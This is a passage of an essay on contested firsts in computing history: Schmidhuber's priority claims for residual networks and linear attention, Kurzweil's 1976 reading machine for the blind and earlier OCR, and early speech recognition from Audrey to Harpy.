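The backward pass multiplies the local rates of change of all the layers it crosses. If each of 20 layers has a rate of 0.5, the signal that reaches the first layer is about a millionth of its original size, so the weights there hardly learn. Sepp Hochreiter, a student of Schmidhuber's at the Technical University of Munich, analysed this problem in his diploma thesis of June 1991. His remedy was a unit connected to itself with a weight of exactly 1, so that it keeps its old value and adds each new contribution to it. The signal doesn't shrink as it passes back through this connection, because it is multiplied by 1 each time.

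*Who invented deep residual learning?* (Schmidhuber, 2025) starts its timeline with this thesis. Hochreiter was working on recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time and feed their outputs back to themselves. He and Schmidhuber used the remedy in long short-term memory (LSTM), a recurrent network they published in 1997. In 2000 Felix Gers, Schmidhuber and Fred Cummins gave LSTM a gate, an adjustable multiplier that lets a unit forget. The timeline then moves to 2015 and ordinary networks, in which signals pass through each layer once.

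Srivastava, Greff and Schmidhuber (2015), in *Highway Networks*, introduced the first of these in May. If x is the input to a layer and H(x) is what an ordinary layer would compute from it, a highway layer gives

y = g·H(x) + (1 − g)·x,

where g is a gate between 0 and 1 that the network computes from the input. In December Kaiming He and three colleagues at Microsoft published the residual network, or ResNet, whose layers give

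y = H(x) + x.

Suppose x is 2 and H(x) is 0.4. The highway layer gives 2 if g is 0, 1.2 if g is 0.5, and 0.4 if g is 1. The residual layer gives 2.4. It has no gate to learn, and H only has to supply the residual, which is the difference between the desired output and the input.

Schmidhuber usually summarizes a ResNet as a highway network whose gates are always open. This is true of his general form of the highway layer, t·H(x) + g·x, which has two independent gates, because setting both to 1 gives the residual layer. It is not true of the formula above, which has a single shared gate. The output of that formula always lies between H(x) and x, so no value of g can produce 2.4. *Residual LSTM* (2017), a paper on speech recognition, presents the highway layer in this single-gate form.

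*Development of Skip Connection in Deep Neural Networks for Computer Vision* (2024), a survey, accepts that ResNet is formally a highway network with all its gates open. It adds that a highway network would have trouble reaching this state through training, because each gate has its own weights to learn. It also says that the two designs had different motives.

In *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) reported that a 56-layer network made more errors than a 20-layer one, even on the pictures it was trained on. The deeper network should have done at least as well on those pictures, because its extra layers could pass their input along unchanged. The researchers thought vanishing signals were an unlikely cause, since they had used a technique that prevents them. They suspected that it is hard to train ordinary layers to pass their input along unchanged.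 A residual layer adds what it computes to its input, so it only has to compute 0 to leave the input unchanged, which is easier to learn.

Their experiments isolated the effect well, because the shortcuts in the networks they compared added no weights. The figures are error rates on ImageNet.

| | Without shortcuts | With shortcuts |
|---|---|---|
| 18 layers | 27.94% | 27.88% |
| 34 layers | 28.54% | 25.03% |

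Extra depth made the network worse without shortcuts but improved it with them. A combination of residual networks, the deepest with 152 layers, won the 2015 ImageNet contest. Its five best guesses included the right label for all but 3.57% of the pictures.

Kaiming He and colleagues cited the highway papers and described them as "concurrent". They gave two differences from their own work: highway gates have weights and can close, and highway networks had not shown better accuracy at depths of more than 100 layers. They also cited older shortcuts, such as a direct connection from a network's input to its output. The word "concurrent" favors He's team, because the first highway paper had been public for seven months. It may still describe the research fairly, since entries for the ImageNet contest were due at the end of September and the team must have been working on theirs over the summer.

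*Training Very Deep Networks*, by Srivastava, Greff and Schmidhuber, reported that simple gradient descent could train highway networks with hundreds of layers, when earlier networks had at most a few tens. He's team then showed that such depth was useful. *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation*, by Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016), compared 50-layer highway and residual networks on ImageNet, and Schmidhuber reports that they did about equally well. If so, removing the highway networks' gates mainly made the design simpler, though this evidence comes from a group with an interest in the answer.

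This is Schmidhuber's strongest case. The central idea, adding something to an unchanged signal, is the same in 1991 and 2015, and the highway network team wrote that LSTM had inspired them, so that influence is documented. Highway networks' influence on ResNet is less certain. A citation shows that He's team knew of the earlier work by December, but not when they learned of it. Even a sceptical commenter in the forum discussion *Who invented deep residual learning?* (2025) had more sympathy for this grievance than for Schmidhuber's others, and called his claims about attention and some other methods tenuous.

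### Attention without softmax

The priority claim for attention rests on algebra that can be checked. A Transformer, the architecture that Ashish Vaswani and colleagues introduced in 2017, turns each word or other item of a sequence into three lists of numbers, called a key, a value and a query. To process an item, it compares that item's query with the keys of the items so far, and the results determine how much of each value it takes.

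Suppose one stored item has the key (1, 0) and the value 3, and another has the key (0, 1) and the value 5. The query is (1, 2). Multiplying the query by each key, number by number, and adding up the products gives scores of 1 and 2.

A standard Transformer passes these scores through a function called softmax, which raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total. (It also rescales the scores first, which doesn't affect the argument.) The weights are e/(e + e²), or about 0.27, and e²/(e + e²), or about 0.73. The output is 0.27 × 3 + 0.73 × 5, or about 4.46. Without softmax, the scores themselves are the weights, and the output is 1 × 3 + 2 × 5 = 13.

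Schmidhuber's 1991 design gets to 13 by another route. It has two networks, and the first, "slow" network learns by gradient descent to change the weights of the second, "fast" one while a sequence is coming in. For each item, the slow network produces a key and a value, multiplies them together and adds the product to the fast weights:

3 × (1, 0) + 5 × (0, 1) = (3, 5).

When the query arrives, the fast network multiplies it by these weights and gets 3 × 1 + 5 × 2 = 13. The two answers always agree, because multiplying each key by the query and then adding gives the same result as adding first and then multiplying by the query.

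Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber proved this in general in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* (2021). The match requires two small adjustments to the 1991 network: removing the extra function it could apply to its fast weights after each change, and computing a separate query instead of using the raw input. Fast weights were older, and so were memories that add up products of this kind, such as Hopfield's. But the authors point out that someone had to supply the patterns those memories associated, whereas the 1991 network learned to produce its own keys and values.

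Leaving out softmax is a larger change. Softmax makes the weights add up to 1, and dividing by the sum of the scores does that too. Here, dividing 13 by 3 gives 4.33, fairly close to the 4.46 from softmax. But softmax also lets the network concentrate on one item. If the query is five times as large, (5, 10), softmax puts more than 99% of the weight on the second item and gives about 4.99, while the simpler average is still 4.33.

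The fast-weight memory also has a fixed size, so items start to interfere with one another. If the network adds a third item with the key (1, 1) and the value 10, the weights become (13, 15). The query (1, 0), which used to return 3, now returns 13. A standard Transformer avoids merging items by keeping every key and value, but its computation then grows with the square of the sequence's length, so a text twice as long takes about four times as much. In 2020, other researchers avoided this growth by replacing softmax with a function that needs less computation, and called the resulting models linear Transformers. The Munich design is closest to these models.

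Schlag and colleagues also used the comparison to work out when linear Transformers run out of memory, and proposed a better way to update them. If a network stores the value 3 under a key and later stores 7 under the same key, plain addition returns 10. Their version first looks up the old value and adds only the difference, 4, so it can return 7. This is a form of the learning rule that Widrow and Hoff devised for ADALINE in 1960. *Fast Weight Programming and Linear Transformers*, a later primer by Irie and Gershman, extends the comparison to models of how connections change in the brain.

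None of this shows that the 1991 work influenced the Transformer. Schlag and colleagues themselves trace the Transformer's attention to a method that Dzmitry Bahdanau and others devised for recurrent networks. They also note that Jimmy Ba and colleagues pointed out a relation between fast weights and attention in 2016, before the Transformer, but this is not evidence that the Transformer's designers used it. The original aims were also different, since neither of Schmidhuber's papers on the method was about processing large amounts of text in parallel. In *Learning Temporary Variable Binding with Dynamic Links*, Schmidhuber (1991) wanted a network to attach contents to variable names for as long as a task required, which does resemble matching values to keys. His journal paper, *Learning To Control Fast-Weight Memories*, offered the method as an alternative to recurrent networks that might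 need less storage, and tested it in two experiments with unknown time delays.

### The claim that it all began in Munich

In June 2026, Schmidhuber combined these claims with several others in *Munich 1991*, written with David Ha of the company Sakana AI (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2026). They date "the first kind of Transformer" to 26 March 1991 and residual learning to 15 June. They also say the group introduced pre-training, in which a network learns from unlabelled data before its main task, and distillation, in which one network learns to imitate another. Ha, who wrote the preface, says that "virtually every core building block" of today's language models appeared within a few months of that year.

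Schmidhuber qualifies the Transformer claim in the same sentence, explaining that people now call the 1991 design an unnormalised linear Transformer. The claim is reasonable with those adjectives, but dropping them inflates it because most readers take "Transformer" to mean the 2017 architecture. Ha's sentence is harder to defend, since even Schmidhuber dates the standard method for training all these networks to 1970.

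Andreas Maier, a computer scientist who writes a newsletter on AI, published a sympathetic reply, *Five Months in Munich*, the same month. He accepts that the mathematics of linear attention already existed in 1991, and thinks it wrong to treat highway networks as mere "concurrent" background to ResNet. But he credits the 2017 team with combining softmax attention, several attention operations running side by side, information about word order, and calculations that suited the available hardware. That combination worked on real text, and no one had built it in 1991. Maier also endorses Schmidhuber's rule that the inventor of a method should get credit for inventing it and the populariser for popularising it. The rule essentially separates priority from influence, and it would settle many of these disputes if both sides followed it.

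The rule does not say how close a match has to be, and critics think Schmidhuber accepts matches that are too loose. One example is his claim about generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces, say, pictures and a second learns to tell them from real ones. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced them under that name in 2014. Schmidhuber (2022), in *Annotated History of Modern AI and Deep Learning*, calls them an instance of his 1990 work on artificial curiosity. In that work, one network learned to predict how the environment would respond to actions, and another learned to choose actions that made those predictions fail.

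Both designs have two networks with opposite goals. But turning the 1990 design into the newer one requires treating each picture as an action and assuming that the environment only reports whether the picture belongs to a given set. This changes what the parts are for, whereas the attention result needs only a change in the order of multiplication. The 1990 design can reasonably be called an ancestor in its general idea, but calling it the same invention is much harder to justify.

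*SchmidhubAI*, a 2026 parody by Smith and Egger, describes an imaginary automated system that finds a precedent by Schmidhuber for any AI paper. The system accepts a connection if anyone can plausibly argue for it, then multiplies the resulting score by at least 1.3. AlexNet gets 0.78 and the 2017 Transformer paper 0.93. The serious point is that a method that always finds a match provides no evidence when it finds one. But the paper is a caricature and doesn't test any of Schmidhuber's actual claims. It also says plainly that his contributions to AI are "genuine, profound, and wide-ranging".

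### A historian who is also a claimant

Schmidhuber has responded to the obvious objection that he is judging his own case. In 2013 he described himself in *My First Deep Learning System of 1991* as "obsessed with proper credit assignment", and put successive drafts of his timeline online so that experts could correct them. In his 2014 survey he admitted to a bias towards his own group. By 2022 he was less apologetic. He quoted the complaint "you are part of history not a historian", and replied that he seemed to know more about the subject than others and so had a duty to record it, "even if that seems to imply a conflict of interest". He wrote that future historians could correct any bias.

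Being a participant doesn't make him wrong, and much of his evidence is dated publications that anyone can look up. He has also put a lot of effort into crediting people he has no connection to, including Linnainmaa, Amari, Fukushima and Zhang, when few others were doing so. His corrections to the history of convolution moved credit between other people and gained him nothing.

Schmidhuber's reason for giving his own group so much space is weaker. He says the group deserves prominence because the most cited neural networks build on its work. The most cited of this century is ResNet, so his argument depends on ResNet descending from the highway network, which is disputed. His choice of events has a similar problem. He picks those that seem most important in hindsight, which favours old ideas that resemble a current success, even if nobody used them in the meantime.

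His dates are therefore more reliable than his claims about influence. A 1991 Munich report can contain a given equation without being the source of later work. The dates alone are useful for forecasting, because they show how long a field can have a central idea before it has the computers, data and supporting techniques to make much use of it. Linear attention existed on paper for 26 years before the Transformer, and the convolutional architecture existed for more than 30 years before it won major contests.

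## Reading machines and the first text recognition for any font

Companies sold machines that read print long before LeCun's convolutional network read zip codes in 1989. This technology, optical character recognition (OCR), turns a picture of printed letters into text a computer can use. Claims to be first are hard to check because firms advertise what their machines can do but keep the methods secret. In a 1978 survey for the US Navy, *An Overview of Optical Character Recognition (OCR) Technology and Techniques*, Gronmeyer, Ruffin and colleagues reported that IBM had been very reluctant to tell them anything despite repeated phone calls.

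The best-known claim comes from Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor who later became famous for his predictions about AI. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, Kurzweil (1999) writes that in 1974 OCR programs could handle "only one or two specialized type styles". He founded Kurzweil Computer Products that year, and says the company developed the first program that could recognise any style of print before the year ended. He did not know what to use it for until a blind man sitting next to him on a plane told him that being unable to read ordinary print was his only real handicap.

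By the end of 1975, Kurzweil's company had combined text recognition for any font ("omni-font"), a flatbed scanner and text-to-speech synthesis. Kurzweil says the company had invented all three, and that the combined machine was the first print-to-speech reading machine for the blind. He announced it in January 1976, and the television newsreader Walter Cronkite had it speak his usual sign-off on the evening news.

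### The optophone

Reading machines of a sort were already more than 60 years old. The physicist Edmund Fournier d'Albe invented the optophone in 1912 to help blind people find the light from doors and windows. He soon adapted it to print, and demonstrated it to British scientists in 1913. *Evolution of Reading Machines for the Blind* (Cooper, Gaitenby and Nye, 1984) describes an improved version that a Scottish firm made after the First World War. The user laid a book face down on a curved glass plate, and a column of five spots of light moved along each line. Each spot had its own musical note, which sounded when the spot crossed black ink, so every letter produced a short run of notes and chords.

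The listener, not the optophone, had to recognise the letters, and a, c, e and o sounded much alike. *Seeking a Reading Machine for the Blind and Discovering the Speech Code* (Shankweiler and Fowler, 2015) reports that Mary Jameson, an exceptionally gifted user, could read about 60 words a minute, but most people managed fewer than five even after much practice. Sighted adults read 200 to 300 words a minute.

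Cooper worked at Haskins Laboratories, a small research institute in New York that took up the problem in 1944. He and his colleagues first hoped that clearer sounds would help. They eventually concluded that any code with a separate sound for each letter would be limited to about 60 words a minute, roughly the same as Morse code. To go faster, a machine would have to identify the letters itself and speak whole words.

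Kurzweil's phrase "print-to-speech" therefore matters, because it excludes the optophone, though not everything that came between the optophone and his machine. By January 1966, reading machines were an established enough field for 61 people from industry, government, education and agencies for the blind to discuss them at a technical session. *Reading Machines for the Blind* (Murphy and Freiberger, 1966) records that session for the US Veterans Administration.

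### Two ways to recognise a C

The simplest way to recognise a letter is to compare it, dot by dot, with stored shapes and choose the one with the fewest mismatches. This works well for a typeface that the machine has stored, but it can fail badly on a new one. Suppose a machine has stored a round C and an E, and then meets a square C:

```
New C     Stored C     Stored E
XXXXX     .XXX.        XXXXX
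X....     X...X        X....
X....     X....        XXXX.
X....     X...X        X....
XXXXX     .XXX.        XXXXX
```

The new square C differs from the stored C in six places and from the stored E in only three, so the machine reads it as an E. Its builders can add the square C to the store, but the next typeface will cause the same trouble.

The alternative is to measure features that stay the same when the typeface changes. A group at MIT led by Samuel Mason took this approach in the 1960s, and Mason explained it in *Reading by Ear* (1966), an episode of the television programme MIT Science Reporter. A spot of light traced the edge of each letter, turning left when it landed on black and right when it landed on white. Wherever the outline stopped moving in one direction and turned back, the computer recorded a 0 if the turning point was in the east or west and a 1 if it was in the north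 or south.

Mason's round C gave the code 0101101101. A larger or bolder C of the same form has the same turning points and therefore the same code, even though many of its dots are in different places. The square C gives 010001 because its ends do not curl, but both codes contain four 0s, since each outline goes out to the right twice and comes back twice. An E has three arms, so its code has six 0s. The number of 0s separates C from E in both typefaces. A practical machine needs several such features, because one isn't enough for a whole alphabet and serifs (the small strokes at the ends of letters) can add turning points.

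An operator taught MIT's machine what its codes meant by typing in the letter whenever a new code appeared. A single printed W produced at least five codes, because the scanner shook slightly and each tracing differed a little. The group had stored 400 or 500 codes after training the machine on one book. Mason said that it then got about half a percent of characters wrong, although it missed about one in 50 in the televised demonstration. The machine did recognize ordinary book print, but its results after training on one book did not show that it could read any typeface.

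### How many typefaces machines could read by 1974

Early inventors already wanted machines that could read all kinds of print. David Shepard, an American codebreaker, built a reading device called Gismo in his spare time in 1951. History of Information's *David Shepard Invents the First OCR System "GISMO"* reprints part of his patent. In it, he complained that existing devices could not handle many varieties of print, and said that his could read "any sort of information" that a machine could sense. Inventors draft patents as broadly as they can, so the claim is evidence of Shepard's aim but doesn't establish what Gismo could do. In 1954 *Reader's Digest* installed a reader based on his work to turn typewritten records into punched cards for its subscription department.

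An early report from the US standards agency, now NIST, stated that nobody had yet built a reader that could handle various typefaces without being altered for each. It suggested studying a proposal by the engineer Jacob Rabinow to standardise typefaces instead. Much of the industry did choose typefaces to suit its machines. Even Shepard later designed special numerals for credit cards, because a simple, open typeface stayed readable when smudged at petrol stations.

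Every quarter, employers sent the US Social Security Administration lists of wages produced on whatever typewriters and printers they owned. In the 1960s IBM built the agency a special machine, the IBM 1975 (a model number, not a date), which read more than 200 typefaces. Gronmeyer and colleagues report that it accepted only 52 to 55% of lines, leaving clerks to punch the rest by hand, and had a misreading rate of about 4%.

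In 1972 the agency asked for bids for a second reader and chose one from Recognition Equipment, a company founded in 1961 to read varied typefaces. The company modified the machine to handle about 400 typefaces. The modified machine accepted 68% of lines, with about the same rate of misreadings.

Kurzweil's description of 1974 is therefore wrong by a factor of at least 100 if it covers every machine. It is much fairer if it covers only what an ordinary customer could buy. Cooper and colleagues write that machines for special OCR typefaces cost around $50,000 in the early 1970s, and that the few readers for many typefaces cost about ten times as much. Kurzweil might also answer that he was writing about programs, whereas the IBM 1975 relied on purpose-built circuits. But specialists already treated reading many typefaces as a subject of its own, and the National Bureau of Standards' 1970 literature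 review, *Research and Development in the Computer and Information Sciences*, has a section on it.

A multifont reader handles only the typefaces its makers prepared it for, even if there are 400 of them, while an omni-font reader should also handle typefaces that nobody prepared it for. If Kurzweil's program could do that in 1974, it was a substantial advance over multifont readers.

The 1978 survey makes the claim harder to judge. It describes both of Kurzweil's machines as omni-font, but adds that the office version, the Kurzweil Data Entry Machine, needed a period of training to adapt it to the material. So "any font" may have meant, at least partly, any font that an operator could train it to read. The survey also applies the term "omni-font" to an IBM machine that sorted mail in New York, but doesn't give a date. A fair test of the claim would measure errors on typefaces new to the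 machine, and the survey has no such figure.

The survey quotes an error rate for Kurzweil's office machine, after training, of 1 character in 20,000 or better on good print. On pages of 2,000 characters, that is one mistake every ten pages, compared with ten mistakes per page at MIT's rate of half a percent. Rabinow told Gronmeyer and colleagues that commercial machines reading machine print normally got 1 character in 100,000 wrong. These figures come from people with products or projects to promote and depend heavily on how clean the print was, so they can't support a precise ranking. Still, 1 in 20,000 would have been very good for a machine that could switch between typefaces.

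### Making the machine talk

Kurzweil's weakest claim is that he invented text-to-speech synthesis. A text-to-speech system has to turn spelling into a list of speech sounds and then produce those sounds so that they run together naturally. Researchers had been working on the second step for years. In 1957 Frances Ingemann at Haskins wrote rules for building any English sentence from its sounds, and the resulting speech was mostly intelligible but wooden. Bell Laboratories had a computer applying such rules in 1961, and by 1968 Ignatius Mattingly at Haskins had a program that also handled stress and intonation.

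In the same year, Noriko Umeda and her colleagues in Japan produced what histories of speech synthesis usually call the first complete text-to-speech system for English. Blind people were an obvious audience for this work in several countries. In Sweden, for example, *Evaluation of a text-to-speech system* (Carlson, Granström and Larsson, 1976) reported tests of how well listeners understood the researchers' system, which was meant to read to blind people, at different speeds.

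Kurzweil's machine spoke through the VOTRAX, a synthesiser that Federal Screw Works already sold. Cooper and colleagues write that Kurzweil's company combined the VOTRAX with the company's own recogniser and existing knowledge about synthesis. The VOTRAX needed phonetic symbols and intonation marks as input, so somebody still had to write or adapt software to produce these from printed words, which was real engineering but not the invention of text-to-speech.

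MIT also has a claim to the first machine to do everything from scanning a page to speaking its text. In 1966 its machine could only spell words aloud, reading "cat" as C-A-T, and Mason hoped to have connected speech within a year or two. MIT Technology Review's *Making Machines that Speak Without an Accent* (2018) calls the 1967 version "the first system capable of scanning text and producing continuous speech". That alumni article is based on the memories of Thomas Barnwell, who built the talking part, so it deserves the same caution as Kurzweil's own account. But there is also a paper from the time by Francis Lee, one of the project's two lead engineers. His *Reading machine* (1969) divides the problem into recognising the characters, converting written language into spoken form and synthesising connected speech, the same tasks that Kurzweil's machine later had to perform.

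Haskins also had a laboratory prototype by about 1973. It read pages typed in a special OCR typeface, looked up each word in a dictionary of more than 150,000 pronunciations, added stress and intonation, and recorded the resulting speech on tape. An editor supplied any missing words. Cooper and colleagues say they could easily have removed the typeface restriction by renting a multifont reader, but could not justify the cost for an experiment.

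Kurzweil's company may well have been the first to build a scanner that read a book face down on glass using a charge-coupled device (CCD), a light-sensitive chip. The company did not invent the CCD, which came out of Bell Laboratories in 1969, and the optophone had already scanned books face down on glass. But MIT's machine used a moving spot of light and a photocell, and nobody could have built a CCD scanner much before the 1970s.

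### What users made of it

Kurzweil says the company had only one working machine when he went on the *Today* show, and it failed a couple of hours before the live broadcast. The chief engineer took it apart and put it back together, but it still didn't work until he slammed it against a table. The singer Stevie Wonder got the first production unit.

By 1978 the machine sold for $50,000, according to Gronmeyer and colleagues. The New York Times' *New library device reads to the blind* describes how Frank Perino, who is blind, used one at the New York Public Library to read "Paul Revere's Ride" for the first time. Perino, who was sure the machine's nasal voice was Swedish, went over the poem line by line, repeating passages and having some words spelled out.

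Later accounts are mixed. An article from the American Foundation for the Blind describes the machine as the size of a washing machine and very slow at reading, with accuracy that was "not stellar", but adds that it could actually read. In the library journal article *Technology for the Handicapped*, Cotter and McCarty (1983) judged that its services to visually impaired people far outweighed its problems.

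The harshest account is by Harvey Lauer, who tested reading machines for the Veterans Administration and had used or taught 14 of them over more than 30 years. In an essay for the American Foundation for the Blind, he writes that the early Kurzweil machines had only 48 kilobytes of memory, too little to do the job well. The Veterans Administration issued some although he and his colleagues objected, and few people used them productively. He dates the first useful automatic reading machines to 1989, when Kurzweil's company and another, Arkenstone, each released one. Lauer had promoted the Stereotoner, a device that turned letter shapes into tones, so he was not neutral. But he admits that the Stereotoner failed too, and he gives Kurzweil's company half the credit for the machines that finally worked.

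Part of the difficulty was understanding synthetic speech. Haskins tested its own on meaningless but grammatical sentences, which prevent listeners from guessing words from context. Listeners got about 22% of the words wrong, compared with 5% for a human voice. Blind students who tried the speech could follow simple prose but struggled with textbooks. Even with perfect text recognition, a machine with similar speech would have been tiring to use.

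Bell (2023), in *Federal Support for the Development of Speech Synthesis Technologies*, argues that the Kurzweil machine succeeded mainly as a symbol. In Bell's view, its promoters presented it as a technological solution to blind people's exclusion, and its fame hid its technical flaws, the federal subsidies it depended on and the barriers to using it. This is a useful correction to the company's story, in which the money came from years of private fundraising and then from Xerox. The machine was still important because it let Perino choose a printed book from a library shelf and read it without waiting for anyone to record it or put it into Braille.

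### What was new in 1976

| Kurzweil's claim | How well it stands |
|---|---|
| In 1974, OCR programs read only one or two typefaces | False of the best machines, fair for most commercial ones |
| His company wrote the first any-font OCR program | At most a qualified first, since others already read hundreds of typefaces and his office machine needed training |
| It invented the CCD flatbed scanner | Plausible for the combination, but not for either part |
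| It invented text-to-speech synthesis | False |
| It built the first print-to-speech reading machine for the blind | A qualified first, as a finished product for ordinary print |

The last claim is the most important, and even with its qualification, the achievement took a lot of work. Haskins had spent decades on speech and deliberately left the recognition of letters to industry. IBM and Recognition Equipment could recognise letters but built machines for clerks. MIT had most of the parts, but in 1966 its machine read strips cut from a book and relied on a computer in another building. Kurzweil's company put recognition and speech into one unit, raised the money, and sold it to libraries, where blind people could use it to read ordinary books.

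Cooper and colleagues had as much reason as anyone to feel overlooked, but they write that people who are good at basic research usually lack the temperament or skill to bring a device to market. They add that blind readers were fortunate that entrepreneurs had made the effort.

A common short version, "first commercial reading machine for the blind", still isn't quite right. The optophone went into commercial production in the 1920s, and before 1976 Telesensory Systems was selling a machine that presented letter shapes to the fingertip. "The first commercial machine that read ordinary print aloud in words" would be more accurate.

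### How the company's wording spread

Kurzweil's own accounts differ. In his 1999 book, he used the phrase "print-to-speech reading machine for the blind", but in *The End of Handicaps, Part 1*, he wrote that a company he founded had "developed the first reading machine". Without "print-to-speech", the claim is false, because a reading machine existed more than 60 years earlier.

Other writers have repeated the story. *Kurzweil Reader*, a page on the Canadian history site That All May Read, includes the blind passenger on the plane and says that the team combined "three new technologies", the same three that Kurzweil lists. *January 13* (Bush, 2011), an entry in a magazine's calendar of anniversaries, credits Kurzweil with unveiling the first reading machine that could turn print into spoken words. Neither credits MIT or Haskins or mentions that the voice came from another company's synthesiser.

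The reference site History of Information describes the machine and its three parts in nearly the same words as Kurzweil, but goes further than he did by calling it "the first practical application of OCR technology". By 1976 *Reader's Digest* had been using OCR for more than 20 years, and according to the site's own page on Shepard, reading credit cards was the first major use of OCR in industry. The two pages contradict each other, probably because each is based on what people have written about the inventor it covers.

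It is hard to prove who copied whom, but accounts that share the same anecdote and the same list of three inventions probably go back to one source, so their agreement adds little evidence that the source was right. Some accounts do keep limiting words. The American Foundation for the Blind, for example, calls Kurzweil's later speech recognition product the first "commercially marketed" one of its kind.

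Machine-generated text can add new errors to old ones. LLMpedia, an encyclopedia generated by language models, calls the Kurzweil machine a landmark and gives its release date as 1978, two years after Kurzweil announced it. It also lists the Department of Veterans Affairs among the project's supporters, although the Veterans Administration did not take that name until 1989.

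## Speech recognition and its claimed firsts

Kurzweil Technologies credits Ray Kurzweil with another first, "the first commercially marketed large-vocabulary speech recognition". IBM and a smaller company, Dragon Systems, have rival claims from the same decade. All three claims could be true, because each describes a different kind of system tested on a different kind of speech. A speech recogniser's error rate is hard to interpret without knowing who spoke to it, what they said and how they spoke.

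### The conditions of a test

A large vocabulary is harder to recognise than a small one because it contains more words that sound alike. Recognising speech from many people is harder than recognising it from one. A speaker-dependent system is trained on samples of a user's voice before use, while a speaker-independent system has to recognise people whose voices it has no samples of. Pauses between words make the task much easier because they mark where each word starts and ends, whereas in continuous speech the system has to find those boundaries. Speech read aloud is also easier to recognise than conversation, in which people hesitate, mumble and start again.

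The usual measure of success is the word error rate. A program lines up the machine's output with a correct transcript and counts the words that the machine replaced (S), left out (D) and added (I). If the correct transcript has N words,

word error rate = (S + D + I) / N.

Suppose someone says, "We need these four items for four weeks", and the machine types, "Oh we need these for items for weeks". The machine added "oh", replaced the first "four" with "for" and left out the second "four". Three errors in eight words give a word error rate of 37.5%. The rate can exceed 100%, since a machine can add any number of words. It also counts all words equally, so the added "oh" counts as much as the missing "four".

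### A toy dog, ten digits and the Shoebox

The first speech recogniser may have been a toy, if responding to one spoken word is enough. Janet Baker, who co-founded Dragon, wrote in Speech Technology that in 1922 a sound-activated dog called Rex could be called out of its kennel by name. Lindgren wrote in *Machine recognition of human language*, a 1965 survey for engineers, that the first automatic recogniser was "probably" an electronic machine that Jean Dreyfus-Graf of Geneva described in 1950. It split sound into six frequency bands, which together moved a pen to draw a different figure for each sound. Dreyfus-Graf compared the figures to Egyptian picture signs, and people still had to read them.

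In 1952, K. H. Davis, R. Biddulph and S. Balashek built a machine at Bell Laboratories that recognized spoken digits. In a vowel, the energy of the voice concentrates at certain frequencies, called formants, which depend on the shape of the mouth and throat. The two lowest formants trace a characteristic path as someone speaks a digit. The machine compared this path with ten stored patterns and chose the best match. It got 97 to 99% of digits right when engineers had adjusted it to the speaker, but only 50 to 60% otherwise. Reading machines that compared letters with stored shapes had the same trouble with new typefaces.

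Most histories call this machine Audrey. The Computer History Museum's *Audrey, Alexa, Hal, and More* gives its accuracy as 90%, but only for its inventor's voice. Lindgren uses the name for a later version, from 1958, and reports 90% accuracy for people who altered their voices to suit it. Later writers may have treated the two machines as one.

IBM's William Dersch showed the Shoebox to the press in 1961 and took it to the Seattle World's Fair in 1962. It used only 31 transistors, recognised the ten digits and six commands, such as "plus" and "total", and operated an adding machine. It distinguished voiced sounds, such as "a" and "m", from sounds made by friction, such as "f", and identified each word by its pattern of the two.

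IBM's company history page *Speech recognition* calls the Shoebox "the world's first speech-recognition system". The same page says that earlier speech-recognition machines used as many as 200 transistors per word, so the claim is false by IBM's own account. IBM could reasonably claim a first for compactness. AI Magazine's *The world's first speech-recognition system was the size of a shoebox* (2025) still repeated the claim in its headline, though the article also describes Audrey, an earlier system that it dates to 1952.

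### Pierce's letter

In 1969 John Pierce, a research executive at Bell Laboratories, attacked the whole field in "Whither Speech Recognition?", a letter to the *Journal of the Acoustical Society of America*. Its abstract, which IEEE (2021) reproduces in its history slides, includes the lines "Speech recognition has glamor. Funds have been available. Results have been less glamorous."

Pierce argued that people understand speech by knowing roughly what a conversation is about and guessing the rest, rather than by recognising each sound. Furui (2015), in *Whither Speech Recognition?*, a Japanese essay that borrows the letter's title, summarises one of Pierce's examples: on a noisy train, a native English speaker can follow a conversation that a foreigner with fluent English cannot. Pierce concluded that a machine for general use would need intelligence and knowledge of English comparable to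 a native speaker's. He also wrote that most people in the field behaved like "mad inventors or untrustworthy engineers" and built elaborate systems from which nobody learned anything certain.

Specialists already accepted part of Pierce's argument. In 1959 Peter Denes and D. B. Fry built a recogniser that combined the sound with the probability that one speech sound would follow another, which doubled the number of words it got right. By 1965, according to Lindgren, almost every serious researcher was calling for more attention to the structure of language. Pierce was right that sound alone is not enough, but he was too pessimistic about what could supply the rest. Simple counts of which words follow which turned out to help a great deal.

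Furui says that Pierce's letter led Bell Laboratories to stop its research on speech recognition, which resumed some years later under a visiting researcher from the Japanese telephone company NTT. Some researchers also blame Pierce for a gap in American government funding from 1975 to 1986. But the letter did not deter every funder, since the Pentagon's research agency, ARPA, began a large speech programme in 1971. When government funding resumed in 1986, researchers were given shared recordings, and a neutral agency scored their results. This partly addressed Pierce's complaint about experiments and made later claims much easier to compare.

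### Harpy and the targets of 1971

ARPA's programme began with written targets, proposed by a group of scientists led by Allen Newell. Within five years, a system was to accept connected speech from many speakers, handle a 1,000-word vocabulary and misunderstand fewer than 10% of sentences. Bruce Lowerre and Raj Reddy of Carnegie Mellon University demonstrated Harpy in September 1976. It had a 1,011-word vocabulary and a word error rate of 3%, and it misunderstood 5% of sentences. In *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding*, Reddy called the project one of the few cases in AI where a five-year prediction came true on time and within budget.

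The test was narrower than the 1,011-word vocabulary suggests. Users asked for documents in sentences that followed a fixed grammar, so Harpy had to choose among an average of only about 33 words at each point. Each of the five speakers had also supplied training sentences. In a separate test on strings of digits, Reddy reported an error rate of 2% with templates fitted to each speaker, 7% with general templates and 20 speakers, and up to 11% over the telephone.

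Reddy claims that Harpy was the first connected-speech system to meet the 1971 specifications. This qualified claim is fair, but saying that Harpy could understand anyone who used its 1,011 words would inflate it.

### Three claims to the first dictation product

Dictation systems had to accept nearly any sentence, so a fixed grammar would not work. IBM and Dragon both used hidden Markov models, which represent speech as a chain of hidden states that each tend to produce certain sounds. The computer looks for the chain that most probably produced the recording.

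Credit for this idea is disputed. MIT Technology Review's *Enter the Dragon* says that Jim Baker, Dragon's other founder, was the first to realise that these models might work for speech. Janet Baker, his wife and business partner, wrote that he introduced them at Carnegie Mellon in 1972, and that Frederick Jelinek's group at IBM developed them independently at about the same time. Her version is more believable because it credits a competitor.

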